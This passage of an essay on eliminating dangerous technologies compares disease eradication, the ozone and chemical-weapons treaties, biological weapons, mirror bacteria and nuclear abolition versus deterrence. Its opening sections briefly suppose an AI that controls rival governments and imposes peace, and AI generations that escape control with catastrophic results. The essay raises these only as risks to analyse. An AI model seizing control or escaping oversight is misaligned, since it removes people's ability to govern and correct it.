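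Even a perfectly behaved AI would leave the missiles in place if it only advised presidents. To end the nuclear danger, it would have to persuade rival governments to disarm, or control them. Governments that do not trust each other's inspectors are unlikely to trust a rival's superintelligence. An AI that imposed peace could also create the permanent tyranny that Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. More modest systems could reduce false alarms or help inspectors without such a dangerous transition, but they would lower the nuclear risk without eliminating it.

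### Why AI may be both kinds of risk

AI could be a lasting danger, although the case for AI as an exit treats it purely as a transition to safety. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology to make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. That danger would last as long as people had access to the systems and grow as more people obtained them. Since nobody can recall copied weights, it might be even harder to end than the danger from a nuclear arsenal, whose warheads governments can count and dismantle.

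The transition to powerful AI may also not happen just once. Developers train one powerful system after another, much as the weapons laboratories went on from the Trinity test to bombs a thousand times more powerful. If each new generation of AI had a 1% chance of escaping control with catastrophic results, and companies produced two generations a year, the chance of having avoided catastrophe would be 82% after ten years and below one half after 35. A series of one-time risks accumulates like a standing risk, so the risk per generation would also have to fall quickly enough for the sum over all generations to stay finite.

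Weapons scientists eventually settled whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere, because nitrogen reacts the same way in every test. One safe superintelligence would be weaker evidence about the next, which might have different abilities and aims. Developers would have to check each new generation, and even a system that passed could change later if people retrained it or gave it new powers.

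## What it takes to eliminate a dangerous technology

If a ban leaves a small chance of breakout each year, the risk accumulates, so it matters how complete the elimination is and whether people can ever stop guarding against the technology's return. Public health officials have faced both questions for more than a century, and their terms for the answers are more precise than those of arms controllers.

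### Control, elimination and eradication

The words come from the Dahlem Workshop, a 1997 meeting on the science of getting rid of infectious diseases. Dowdle, in *The Principles of Disease Elimination and Eradication*, gives its definitions:

- Control: deliberate efforts bring a disease down to a locally acceptable level, and have to continue to keep it there. Example: diarrhoeal diseases.
- Elimination of disease: cases fall to zero in a defined area, but the efforts have to continue. Example: tetanus in newborn babies.
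- Elimination of infections: infection itself falls to zero in a defined area, and people still have to prevent its return. Examples: measles and polio.
- Eradication: infection falls permanently to zero worldwide, and nobody needs to do anything more. Example: smallpox.
- Extinction: the agent no longer exists in nature or in any laboratory. There is no example.

Tetanus bacteria live in soil, so health workers can protect every newborn from the disease but cannot get rid of the bacteria. A country can stop measles spreading altogether, but travellers will bring it back if people stop vaccinating.

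On the Dahlem list, a treaty that caps an arsenal counts as control, and a region whose states have all given up a weapon has achieved elimination. The list has no term for a world where nobody has the weapon but inspectors must keep looking for it. Abolishing a technology can usually do no more than this, because people still know how to make it.

Using the word "elimination" loosely can do harm. *Quantitative analyses and modelling to support achievement of the 2020 goals*, a study of neglected tropical diseases, objects that officials now say "elimination as a public health problem" when they mean control. If they then cut back their efforts, as the experience with leprosy suggests, progress stalls at best and the disease may rebound. A government that declared a weapon eliminated and then cut the inspectors' budget would run the same risk.

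### Why the last case is worth so much

Controlling a disease costs money every year. Eradicating it costs more for a while and then very little, because people can stop vaccinating. In *Eradication versus control*, the economist Scott Barrett calls the saving a "dividend" and treats eradication as an investment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the world spends 90 million dollars a year to keep a disease rare, and that spending another 30 million a year for ten years would eradicate it. At a discount rate of 3%, the extra spending has a present value of about 256 million dollars, while saving 90 million in every later year has a present value of about 2.2 billion.

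Stopping just short of eliminating a threat is therefore a poor bargain, because almost the full cost continues forever without the savings that elimination would bring. *Optimal Disease Eradication* (Barrett and Hoel, 2007) uses a formal model to show that, where eradication is feasible, the best policy is either a low vaccination rate or eradication, never a high rate kept up indefinitely.

Barrett estimates that about $100 million of international funding for smallpox eradication saved the world $1.35 billion a year, a return of roughly 450 to 1 on that funding. Rich countries paid about a third of the cost of clearing smallpox from poor ones, so the return on all the spending would be nearer 150 to 1.

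Polio shows what can happen when an eradication campaign falls just short. When Barrett wrote in 2004, the campaign expected to eradicate polio around 2005, and the world expected to save 1.5 billion dollars a year once vaccination stopped. *Possible Paths to Measles Eradication* credits the campaign with eradicating two of the three wild polioviruses, but the third was still circulating in Pakistan and Afghanistan twenty years after the target date. Dowdle adds that failure damages health workers' confidence and programmes' credibility, and that a campaign can draw money away from more important diseases.

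Abolishing a technology usually saves less money than eradicating a disease, because someone has to keep paying for inspections. But it can also prevent a catastrophe, a benefit Barrett did not need to include in the calculations for smallpox.

### Why the weakest country decides the result

A country can control a disease by itself, but eradication succeeds only if even the place with the worst conditions eliminates it. For polio in 2004, Barrett thought that place might be the Nigerian state of Kano. Sweden's progress made little difference to whether polio would be eradicated.

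Suppose nine countries have eliminated a disease and a tenth still has cases. Ending vaccination is worth 100 million dollars to each of the nine and 20 million to the tenth. If clearing the disease would cost the tenth country 10 million, it needs only an assurance that the others will not let the infection back in. If it would cost 50 million, the tenth country will not do it, although the world as a whole would gain a net 870 million. The World Health Organization (WHO) cannot punish the country, but the other nine can cover the missing 30 million and still gain far more than they spend.

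Smallpox eradication was worth about 5 billion dollars to the United States alone, so according to Barrett it had reason to pay the entire international cost. It contributed more than any other country, but the campaign stayed short of money until others, especially Sweden, made up the difference. Barrett suspects that each government hoped the rest would pay. The poorest countries also had more urgent problems. In Ethiopia, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond*, famine was a far bigger problem than the mild form of smallpox circulating there.

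### Smallpox

Few diseases have been as well suited to eradication as smallpox. Dowdle lists three main signs that a disease is a good candidate: an effective way to stop transmission, a practical way to detect infection, and a pathogen that cannot survive without people. Smallpox had all three, since the vaccine worked, almost every patient developed a distinctive rash, and the virus had no animal host. Even so, the team that ran the campaign thought it had only narrowly succeeded.

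The last natural case of smallpox occurred in a hospital cook in Somalia in October 1977. The following year a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, died of a strain that a laboratory in her building was studying. Each affected country had to go at least two years without a case while teams searched for new ones, and international commissions then checked the evidence. WHO offered 1,000 dollars to anyone who reported a genuine case. It declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980.

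The smallpox virus survived the eradication of the disease. About 75 laboratories held it in the mid-1970s, and WHO persuaded them to destroy their stocks or hand them over. Since the 1980s there have been two official collections, one in the United States and one in Russia. WHO's member states have repeatedly put off destroying them because some scientists want the virus for testing drugs and vaccines. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials of the virus in a storeroom at the US National Institutes of Health. The Soviet Union, which had proposed the eradication campaign in 1958, prepared smallpox as a weapon, according to former officials of its biological weapons programme.

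Several governments still keep smallpox vaccine in reserve, although under Dahlem's definition of eradication they should no longer need it. Destroying the last samples of the virus might not remove the risk, since scientists may be able to recreate it. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that reconstitutes an eradicated agent. A laboratory working on the virus might be harder to recognise than a person with ordinary smallpox, whose illness would be easy to identify.

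### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons did their damage through ordinary commercial use, so the Montreal Protocol had to change what factories made and what customers bought. Wealthy countries agreed to end most production by 1996 and poorer ones by 2010. The treaty restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, which gave hesitant governments a reason to join, and rich countries pay into a fund that covers poorer countries' extra costs. These two measures are Barrett's solution to the problem of the last country. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty, and the world has phased out about 99% of the production and use of the chemicals it controls.

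Good substitutes made the ban on chlorofluorocarbons cheap. Manufacturers turned first to related compounds that did less harm to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons, which do none but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments made a further agreement to cut hydrofluorocarbons as well.

Governments report their own production, and independent stations around the world measure what is in the air. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although reported production was close to zero. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities raided factories, and emissions fell back within a few years. Hardly any other treaty has an independent check like this, which works even when a government does not know or will not admit what its factories are doing.

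Old refrigerators and insulating foam still leak ozone-depleting chemicals, and some uses of these chemicals remain legal. The ozone layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 state in the 2060s. The ban will have to stay in force, since any competent chemical firm could resume production.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, prohibits having or using these weapons, and 193 states belong to it. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors from the treaty's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, watched as the owners burned or neutralised them. The United States destroyed the last declared munition, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, at a depot in Kentucky on 7 July 2023.

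Only declared stockpiles of chemical weapons have been destroyed. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and surrendered 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later concluded that Syria's air force dropped sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in 2017. According to the British government, two Russian agents poisoned a former spy with a nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, less than six months after Russia announced that it had destroyed its last stocks. Russia denies the accusation. Since the last declared stockpile was destroyed, the OPCW has found tear gas, which the convention forbids as a weapon of war, in samples from the front line in Ukraine.

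Governments found chemical weapons fairly easy to give up because they are of limited use against a modern army. Troops have masks and protective suits, and gas drifts with the wind. The weapons remain effective against civilians without masks, and Syria used them that way. Syria also used chlorine, which no treaty can abolish because cities need it to purify water.

Members also don't make full use of the treaty's inspection powers. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member state, but no government has ever done so. Doing so would take both suspicions and the political will to act on them. Still, the convention has eliminated nearly all of the world's known chemical weapons stocks, so gas warfare on the scale of the First World War is no longer possible unless someone rebuilds an industry to support it.

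### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 came into force in 1975 with no inspectors. A government that suspected cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had already abandoned its programme in 1969, partly because its leaders thought nuclear weapons made germ weapons unnecessary.

The Soviet Union was one of the three official custodians of the Biological Weapons Convention, but it expanded its biological weapons programme after signing. It employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of the work in a supposedly civilian drug organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. A defector described the programme to British intelligence in 1989, and President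 Boris Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992. Russia, the United States and Britain later agreed to visit each other's facilities, but the agreement collapsed without giving visitors access to Russia's military laboratories.

Inspection might not have caught the Soviet programme. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with sweeping powers spent four years in Iraq before its government admitted making biological weapons. Vaccine factories and weapons factories share much of their equipment, and a programme can restart from a small sample. The United States used such arguments in 2001 when it rejected a plan for routine inspections, adding that they would expose commercial and defence secrets. Yet even imperfect inspection would have made an organisation as large as the Soviet one riskier to run, and the deadly leak at Sverdlovsk harder to explain away.

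The treaty has had some effect. No government today openly claims a right to such weapons, and armies do not train to use them as they train with artillery. But outsiders cannot tell how many countries have complied, and American officials still accuse Russia and North Korea of running offensive programmes. In Dahlem's terms, the treaty has achieved control, though how well that control works is unknown.

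### Mirror bacteria

Unlike the other cases, mirror bacteria have not been created, so there is nothing to destroy. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, recommended that nobody create them unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The 38 signatories included scientists who had once hoped to make them. Discussing the 2003 outbreak of the respiratory disease SARS, Barrett noted that acting early is economically attractive because eliminating a new disease before it is established requires far fewer vaccinations than eliminating it later. Preventing an organism from existing is cheaper still.

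Adamala and colleagues judged the usual safeguards inadequate. Designers could make a mirror bacterium that could survive only in laboratory conditions, but evolution, human error or deliberate modification might undo that restriction. High-security laboratories have accidents. Medicines might protect some people, but nobody could treat all the wild plants and animals at risk. Protection therefore has to come almost entirely from preventing mirror bacteria from being created.

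Giving up mirror life appears to sacrifice little. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) finds few foreseeable benefits beyond scientific curiosity. Mirror-image molecules, which cannot reproduce, could make longer-lasting medicines, but chemists can produce them without a living organism. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, contrasts mirror life with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and once seemed to have peaceful uses in large-scale excavation.

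Doubts about the biology remain. The American Association of Immunologists (2025) quotes one immunologist who thought the warning paid too little attention to the immune system's ability to respond and to the many drugs available. The worst predictions are hard to test because confirming some of them would require making the organism. If the sceptic is right, the world loses little by holding back, so precaution is easier to defend here than for a technology with great benefits.

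By late 2026 the effort to prevent the creation of mirror organisms had wide support but little legal force. In March the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called the risks "extraordinarily high" in a brief summarised by United Nations University. UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a global moratorium. Two private funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not fund work on creating mirror organisms, according to the news site ECOticias. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funds for such work but acknowledges that stopping all privately funded work would require further legislation. No binding global prohibition exists, according to the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

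Scientists also disagree about where to draw the line. The UK Government's *Mirror life*, a note on an expert meeting in January 2025, stresses the difference between mirror components and anything able to reproduce. Regulating only the finished organism would come too late, and banning every component would block useful medicines. Adamala and colleagues would stop a few advanced steps toward a mirror organism and leave most of the chemistry unrestricted. The Straits Times suggests closer scrutiny as research approaches a living cell, which is flexible but depends on someone noticing how close the research has come.

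RAND, an American research organisation, thinks there are few reliable warning signs that someone is about to create mirror life, and that defence might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. RAND wants the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers, because it considers secrecy unworkable and warns that an effort confined to American allies could provoke a race to build a mirror organism. Adamala and colleagues thought the ability to build one was at least a decade away, and Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, estimated 10 to 30 years.

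### Conditions for success

Five conditions help to explain these results.

| Condition | Smallpox | Ozone-depleting chemicals | Chemical weapons | Biological weapons | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible signature | Strong: a distinctive rash | Strong: traces in the air | Good for large stocks, poor for small ones | Weak | Weak |
| Available substitutes | Nobody needed the disease | Good | Conventional arms | Conventional and nuclear arms | Good |
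| Low military value | Mostly, but the Soviet Union disagreed | Yes | Against prepared troops | Disputed | Probably |
| Few producers | Two official collections | Few large firms at first | Few for nerve agents, many for chlorine | Few known | None yet, and few capable |
| Slow re-creation | Yes, but less so as biology advances | No | Moderately | No, if samples survive | Yes, for now |

The Montreal Protocol succeeded in phasing out most ozone-depleting chemicals even though factories could easily make them again. Illegal production could be detected in the atmosphere, and firms that complied could sell substitutes, so cheats had little to gain and a fair chance of being caught. Biological weapons production leaves no comparable trace. Several governments that could have built these weapons chose not to, but the Soviet Union, which built the most, did so for nearly two decades before a defector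 supplied convincing proof.

A technology that is hard to detect is easier to prevent if it takes a long time to re-create. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors have a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret weapons programme. A programme that needs one year has a 70% chance of finishing undetected, while one that needs ten years has a chance of 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. If the yearly chance of discovery were only 10%, the ten-year programme would escape notice about 35% of the time. This helps explain why mirror bacteria are a reasonable candidate for prevention despite the lack of warning signs, and why the case would weaken if the work became quick.

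Military value is the least stable condition because it depends on what a government thinks its rivals are doing. American and Soviet leaders considered similar weapons around 1970 and made opposite decisions. A mirror bacterium would probably kill its maker's own population, but RAND lists the belief that it could be a controllable weapon as one reason somebody might try to make one.

Five cases are too few to show how much each condition contributed, and the conditions are not independent. Companies put more effort into finding substitutes for chlorofluorocarbons once a ban looked likely, so the prospect of a treaty can help create the conditions for its success. Nuclear weapons leave strong detectable traces but have great military value. A ban on superintelligence would face difficulties both in detecting development and in finding substitutes.

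### Knowledge that nobody can destroy

One objection to elimination is that people cannot deliberately forget an invention. Bostrom compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. The published literature on nerve agents, for example, will still exist after every stockpile is gone. A ban may also disarm only those who obey it.

Written instructions are often not enough to recreate a technology, because much practical skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. When the United States set out to renew some of its nuclear warheads in the 2000s, it found it could no longer make a classified material called Fogbank. The factory was gone, few records survived and most of the experienced staff had left. Relearning the process took years and cost tens of millions of dollars, even though the government had made the material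 before and wanted it badly.

Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money, trained scientists and a plan to make tons of the agent. The attack killed 13 people, far fewer than the cult had hoped, and its biological attacks apparently killed nobody. A state would do better, but it would need many specialists and several years, during which others might discover the program. If nobody has practised a skill for a generation, even a determined government may at first be able to do much less than the published science describes.

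Norms can also keep a capability out of use. Most governments that could make chemical weapons do not, and young chemists have little chance of an open career in the field, so fewer people have the skill. The United States responded to Syria's chemical attacks with missile strikes in 2017 and 2018. The strikes did not end the war or bring down the government that ordered the attacks, so the penalty was probably too light to discourage a ruler fighting for survival.

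These barriers make a capability harder and slower to rebuild, but technology can weaken them. Software that guides a novice through a procedure, or a company that sells a difficult step as a service, replaces skill that people once had to acquire. The Straits Times cites Dario Amodei's argument that AI more powerful than any existing system could considerably shorten the route to a mirror bacterium. Anyone who relies on these barriers to prevent a technology from being built therefore has to keep reassessing them.

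## Nuclear weapons: abolition or deterrence

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had very few. It offered to give them up under international control, but the Soviet Union refused the terms. The two countries disagreed mostly about who had to take the first risk, and governments still disagree about that.

### The Baruch Plan

Early that year, a committee under the American officials Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed that an international agency control atomic energy and that the United States eventually give up its bombs. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman would not give them up without a guarantee that the Soviet Union could not build its own. He sent the financier Bernard Baruch to the United Nations with a tougher version of the proposal.

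Baruch's speech of 14 June 1946, which appears in full in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), had four main elements:

- An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, starting with control of uranium and thorium supplies, and would license and inspect the rest.
- Only the Authority could do research on atomic explosives, so that its staff would know enough to recognise secret work.
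- Anyone who held a bomb illegally or seized one of the Authority's plants would face penalties fixed in advance, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to block them.
- The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had, but only once the controls were working.

International ownership was meant to make inspection easier. An inspector at a national uranium plant has to judge what its owners intend, but if only the Authority may run such plants, any other plant is proof of cheating. Baruch still worried that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret.

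Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later. Its main proposal was an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, which the American ambassador in Moscow quoted in a telegram home (Smith, 1946). The Soviet Union later accepted permanent inspection, but within the Security Council system, where it had a veto.

The two governments disagreed about whether inspection or disarmament should come first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and factories to foreigners while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have given up its bombs, its main advantage over a much larger Soviet army in Europe, before anybody could check for cheating. At the end of December the UN's atomic energy commission approved Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The vote had no effect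 because the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council. According to a history published by OSTI, the US Energy Department's information office, the plan was dead by early 1947.

Stalin might have rejected the Baruch Plan even on better terms. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on his cables, he had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin believed the same of Truman. People still look to the episode for precedents, and Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) does so for AI.

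### The case for abolition

Abolitionists need four premises: that nuclear war would be an unacceptable catastrophe, that deterrence must never fail, that it will eventually fail, and that a world without nuclear weapons would be safer.

Few people dispute that a large nuclear war would be catastrophic. In *The Fate of the Earth* (1982), the American writer Jonathan Schell argued that because such a war might end the human species, nobody has the right to risk it, even if the probability is low. Most researchers now think extinction unlikely, but the argument keeps much of its force if the war would kill billions of people rather than everyone.

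The demand that deterrence never fail arises because a state risk accumulates for as long as the dangerous condition lasts. A conventional army can lose a battle and recover, but a single failure of deterrence between the largest nuclear powers could kill more people than any previous war.

The claim that deterrence will fail gained respectability in January 2007, when George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former secretaries of state, William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate's armed services committee, called for a world free of nuclear weapons in the *Wall Street Journal*. They thought deterrence had worked between the two superpowers during the Cold War but was becoming more dangerous as more states acquired the bomb. They also thought it might not work at all against terrorists, who have no territory to threaten.

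The political scientist Scott Sagan thinks it may not be possible to keep the present nuclear order. If the nuclear states keep their weapons, he argues, others will eventually want them too, so the choice is between moving towards zero nuclear weapons and living in what a Cold War analyst called a "nuclear armed crowd" (Sagan (2009), in *Shared responsibilities for nuclear disarmament*). History only partly supports his argument, since North Korea built a bomb even though the superpowers had made deep cuts in their arsenals.

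Governments without nuclear weapons have pushed for abolition. In 2017, 122 of them voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans possessing the weapons and threatening to use them, and so bans deterrence. It came into force in 2021. No nuclear-armed state or member of NATO, the American-led alliance, has joined, and so far the treaty binds only countries that had already given up the option of having nuclear weapons. Supporters hope it will attach the same stigma to nuclear weapons that chemical weapons carry.

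### False alarms and accidents

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Tension was high because the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the warning as a false alarm. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and ground radar showed no missiles. The satellites had detected sunlight reflected from high clouds, not rocket exhaust.

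In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket to study the northern lights. Russian radar operators thought it might be a missile from an American submarine, perhaps one meant to blind their defences before a larger attack. Norway had warned Russia weeks earlier, but the message never reached the radar crews. President Yeltsin reportedly opened the briefcase from which he could authorise a nuclear launch. Within minutes it became clear that the rocket was heading away from Russia.

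Analysts disagree about how dangerous these episodes were. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have waited for the radar. In 1995 Russia and the United States were on good terms, so an attack made little sense. But it is worrying that in both cases people relied on context to dismiss the alarm, because in a severe crisis the context might have made the alarm more believable.

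The public also learns about near misses late. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a Soviet submarine commander who thought he was under attack wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo, and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Beard and Bronson note that the incident was largely unknown until 2002, so any count of near misses is probably too low.

Sagan had already searched American records for such cases. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how, during the same crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota shot at a bear climbing the fence, thinking it was an intruder, and set off an alarm. Because the alarm was wrongly wired at an airfield in Wisconsin, pilots there ran to interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving towards the planes and flashing his lights.

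His most troubling finding is that safeguards sometimes created dangers of their own. The US Air Force kept a bomber circling near its early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, commanders could find out whether it had broken down or been attacked. In January 1968 that bomber caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base with four hydrogen bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs blew up, but there was no nuclear explosion. If the plane had hit the radar, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, as it would have in a Soviet attack.

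Sagan also found that officers tended to treat a near miss as proof that the system worked. Their view has some support, since in more than 80 years there has been no accidental nuclear explosion and no government has launched a nuclear weapon on a false alarm. But luck could explain that record about as well as good design.

### How deterrence is supposed to work

In 1946, the year of Baruch's speech, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the chief purpose of armed forces had been to win wars, but would now be to avert them. To deter an attack, a country needs weapons that can survive it and strike back, known as a second-strike force.

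Suppose a country has 400 warheads on missiles in fixed silos and 300 on submarines, and an enemy's surprise attack destroys nine-tenths of the silos. If the submarines are at sea, 340 warheads survive, and the attacker can expect to lose its cities. If they are in port and the enemy sinks them all, only 40 warheads survive, and an attacker with good missile defences might be tempted to strike. For deterrence, the total number of warheads therefore matters less than the number that would survive an attack.

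When both sides have secure second-strike forces, the result is mutual assured destruction. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, set the standard that the United States should be able to absorb a Soviet attack and still kill at least a fifth of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He argued that more warheads beyond that level added little.

Technology can upset the balance. If it takes two warheads to destroy a silo, attacking a missile that carries one warhead uses more warheads than it destroys. If the missile carries ten, the attacker destroys ten warheads with two, and each side has reason to fear that the other will strike first. The strategist Thomas Schelling regretted that the superpowers had missed an early chance to restrain missiles with several warheads. He also recalled, in *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009), that the United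 States needed about two decades to work out how to protect its forces, for instance by spacing its silos so that one enemy weapon could not destroy two missiles.

In 1981 the political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might be good for peace. Leaders often start conventional wars because they misjudge their chances, he reasoned, but they can easily see that attacking a nuclear power could lead to the destruction of several of their own cities. Even a poor country with a few hidden bombs could therefore deter a strong one.

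Sagan, who debated Waltz for years about nuclear deterrence, objects that military organisations and civilian bureaucracies control the weapons, "not ... states or statesmen", as the abstract in Stanford FSI's *Arms Control* puts it. Even if the head of government is rational, an army may have its own plans, hide its mistakes or neglect to protect its missiles. Both men could cite the Kargil war of 1999, in which Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held territory a year after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear bombs. The fighting stayed limited, as Waltz would expect. But the Pakistani army planned the operation, and the prime minister later said he had not known the full plan.

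Most supporters of deterrence are more cautious than Waltz. The Harvard Nuclear Study Group, whose six members included Sagan, published *Living with Nuclear Weapons* in 1983. They held that people could not unlearn how to make the bomb, and that both total disarmament and a return to American superiority were illusions. They favoured gradually making war less likely through secure forces, better communication and arms control. The American Catholic bishops, who started from opposition to nuclear weapons, reached a similar position that year. Sagan, in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, quotes their "strictly conditional acceptance" of deterrence as a step towards disarmament.

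The two 1983 positions call for different policies. A government should work to make deterrence stable in either case, but if deterrence is a temporary solution rather than a permanent one, the government also needs a way to stop relying on it.

### Did the bomb keep the peace?

The main evidence for deterrence is that the great powers have not fought a world war since 1945. Boulevard Extérieur's *Une fausse bonne idée*, a French argument against abolition, points out that the world had no nuclear weapons in 1914 or 1939, and that the wars that began in those years killed about 80 million people. Lowther (2009), in *Challenging Nuclear Abolition*, argues that nuclear weapons also push America's enemies towards forms of violence that do not threaten its existence.

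Other changes after 1945 may also help explain why there has not been another world war. The political scientist John Mueller thinks the memory of the Second World War was enough, since it had already shown how destructive another would be. He compares nuclear war to jumping from the fiftieth floor and conventional world war to jumping from the fifth, and observes that hardly anyone who enjoys life would do either. Waltz himself had earlier credited the stability of a world with only two great powers. Others point to trade, the spread of democracy, or American alliances that kept Germany and Japan from rearming on their own.

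The outbreak of war in 1939 is a problem for Mueller's argument that the fear of another conventional world war was enough to keep the peace. The First World War had shown Europe how destructive such a war could be, and Hitler started another twenty-one years later. The argument that peace depended on there being only two great powers is hard to apply after 1991, when the Soviet Union collapsed and peace between the great powers continued. Nuclear weapons have been present throughout the peace since 1945, which counts in favour of deterrence as the explanation, but trade and American alliances have been present for most of it too.

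The decline in large wars may also be due to chance. The European powers did not fight one another between 1871 and 1914, before nuclear weapons existed. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who studied wars between states since 1823, calculated in 2018 that the decline would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be statistically distinguishable from chance.

Kennedy and Khrushchev plainly feared nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and both made concessions because of it. But Khrushchev had put missiles in Cuba partly to make up for the Soviet Union's weaker nuclear force, so nuclear weapons also helped cause the crisis. Nuclear weapons do not deter every attack. Egypt and Syria invaded territory held by Israel in 1973, Argentina seized the British-ruled Falkland Islands in 1982, and China and the Soviet Union, both nuclear powers by then, fought on their border in 1969.

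Nuclear weapons have probably made leaders more careful in the worst crises, but nobody knows how many great-power wars they prevented, and it could be none. Schelling cautions that deterrence alone does not explain why nobody has used the weapons since 1945. By his count, nuclear powers fought about eight wars against opponents who could not retaliate in kind, and did not use the bomb. He attributes this restraint to a taboo, which might survive large cuts in the arsenals.

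### Schelling's nervous world

In a 2009 essay, Schelling questioned whether a world without nuclear weapons would be safer. He complained that hardly any advocates of abolition had explained why it would be, although strategists had spent half a century studying the stability of a world with nuclear weapons.

Schelling starts by asking what it means to "have" the bomb. Switzerland, he says, doesn't really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. A disarmed nuclear power would be in the same position, since it would still have its scientists, laboratories and perhaps some hidden material. The important fact about each country would be how many weapons it could make and how quickly. The United States took about five years to build its first bombs, but Schelling thought a country that had already made them might need only weeks.

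If two such countries moved towards war, each would have to assume that the other would rearm, so each would start first if it could. Whoever finished first would briefly have a nuclear monopoly, and could use it to bomb the other side's laboratories or demand surrender. Every former nuclear power would therefore keep plans to rearm at the slightest alarm, with targets already chosen. "It would be a nervous world," Schelling concludes. He prefers a stable nuclear balance to a world in which any war might become a race to build nuclear weapons.

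Sagan offers three replies. The first is that major powers would punish cheating more firmly than they do now, because they could no longer assume that their own arsenals would deter the cheat. The second is that the ability to rebuild would itself deter rearmament, since a government that rushed to rearm would know that others would follow. Schell had made a similar suggestion in *The Abolition* (1984), but the British official Michael Quinlan doubted it because it assumes "a worldwide and long-sighted wisdom". Sagan's third reply is that a world full of nuclear arsenals needs such wisdom even more, and that a lapse would do less damage in a disarmed world.

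The first two replies work only if everyone can detect rearmament early. If a new bomb takes a year to build and inspectors notice in the first month, the cheating government gains almost nothing, because others have eleven months to respond. But a government that has hidden enough plutonium for ten bombs may need only days to build one. Schelling observed that enough plutonium for one bomb would fit in the freezing compartment of his refrigerator.

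Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, point out that assembling a weapon is much harder to detect than making the material for it, because assembly can take place in a small laboratory. They add that AI and 3D printing may help secret work advance faster than governments improve detection, although AI can also help inspectors search satellite images and trade records.

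Accounting for old material is the hardest part of verifying abolition. When the US government published its plutonium accounts in 1996, the records and the actual stocks differed by 2.8 tonnes out of about 111. Most of the gap was probably waste and measurement error, not theft. But 2.8 tonnes would make 350 bombs at 8 kilograms each, and a rival could not be sure that it was all waste. South Africa's experience is more encouraging. It dismantled its six bombs before it told the world about them in 1993, and inspectors who had free access to its records and sites were satisfied. But its programme was tiny and it was eager to convince people, and the same task in Russia or the United States would be vastly larger.

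O'Hanlon (2012) accepts abolition as a goal but wants any treaty to state in advance when major powers could rearm after a violation. Clear rules might make a panic less likely, but they would also give every government a legal reason to keep its rearmament plans ready, which is what Schelling feared. On present evidence, Schelling has the stronger argument about the last step to zero, though he also thought large reductions from thousands of warheads made sense.

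### Estimates of the chance of nuclear war

How much danger people should accept to get rid of nuclear weapons depends on how dangerous the weapons are now. No two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war, so analysts have to estimate the chance of one indirectly.

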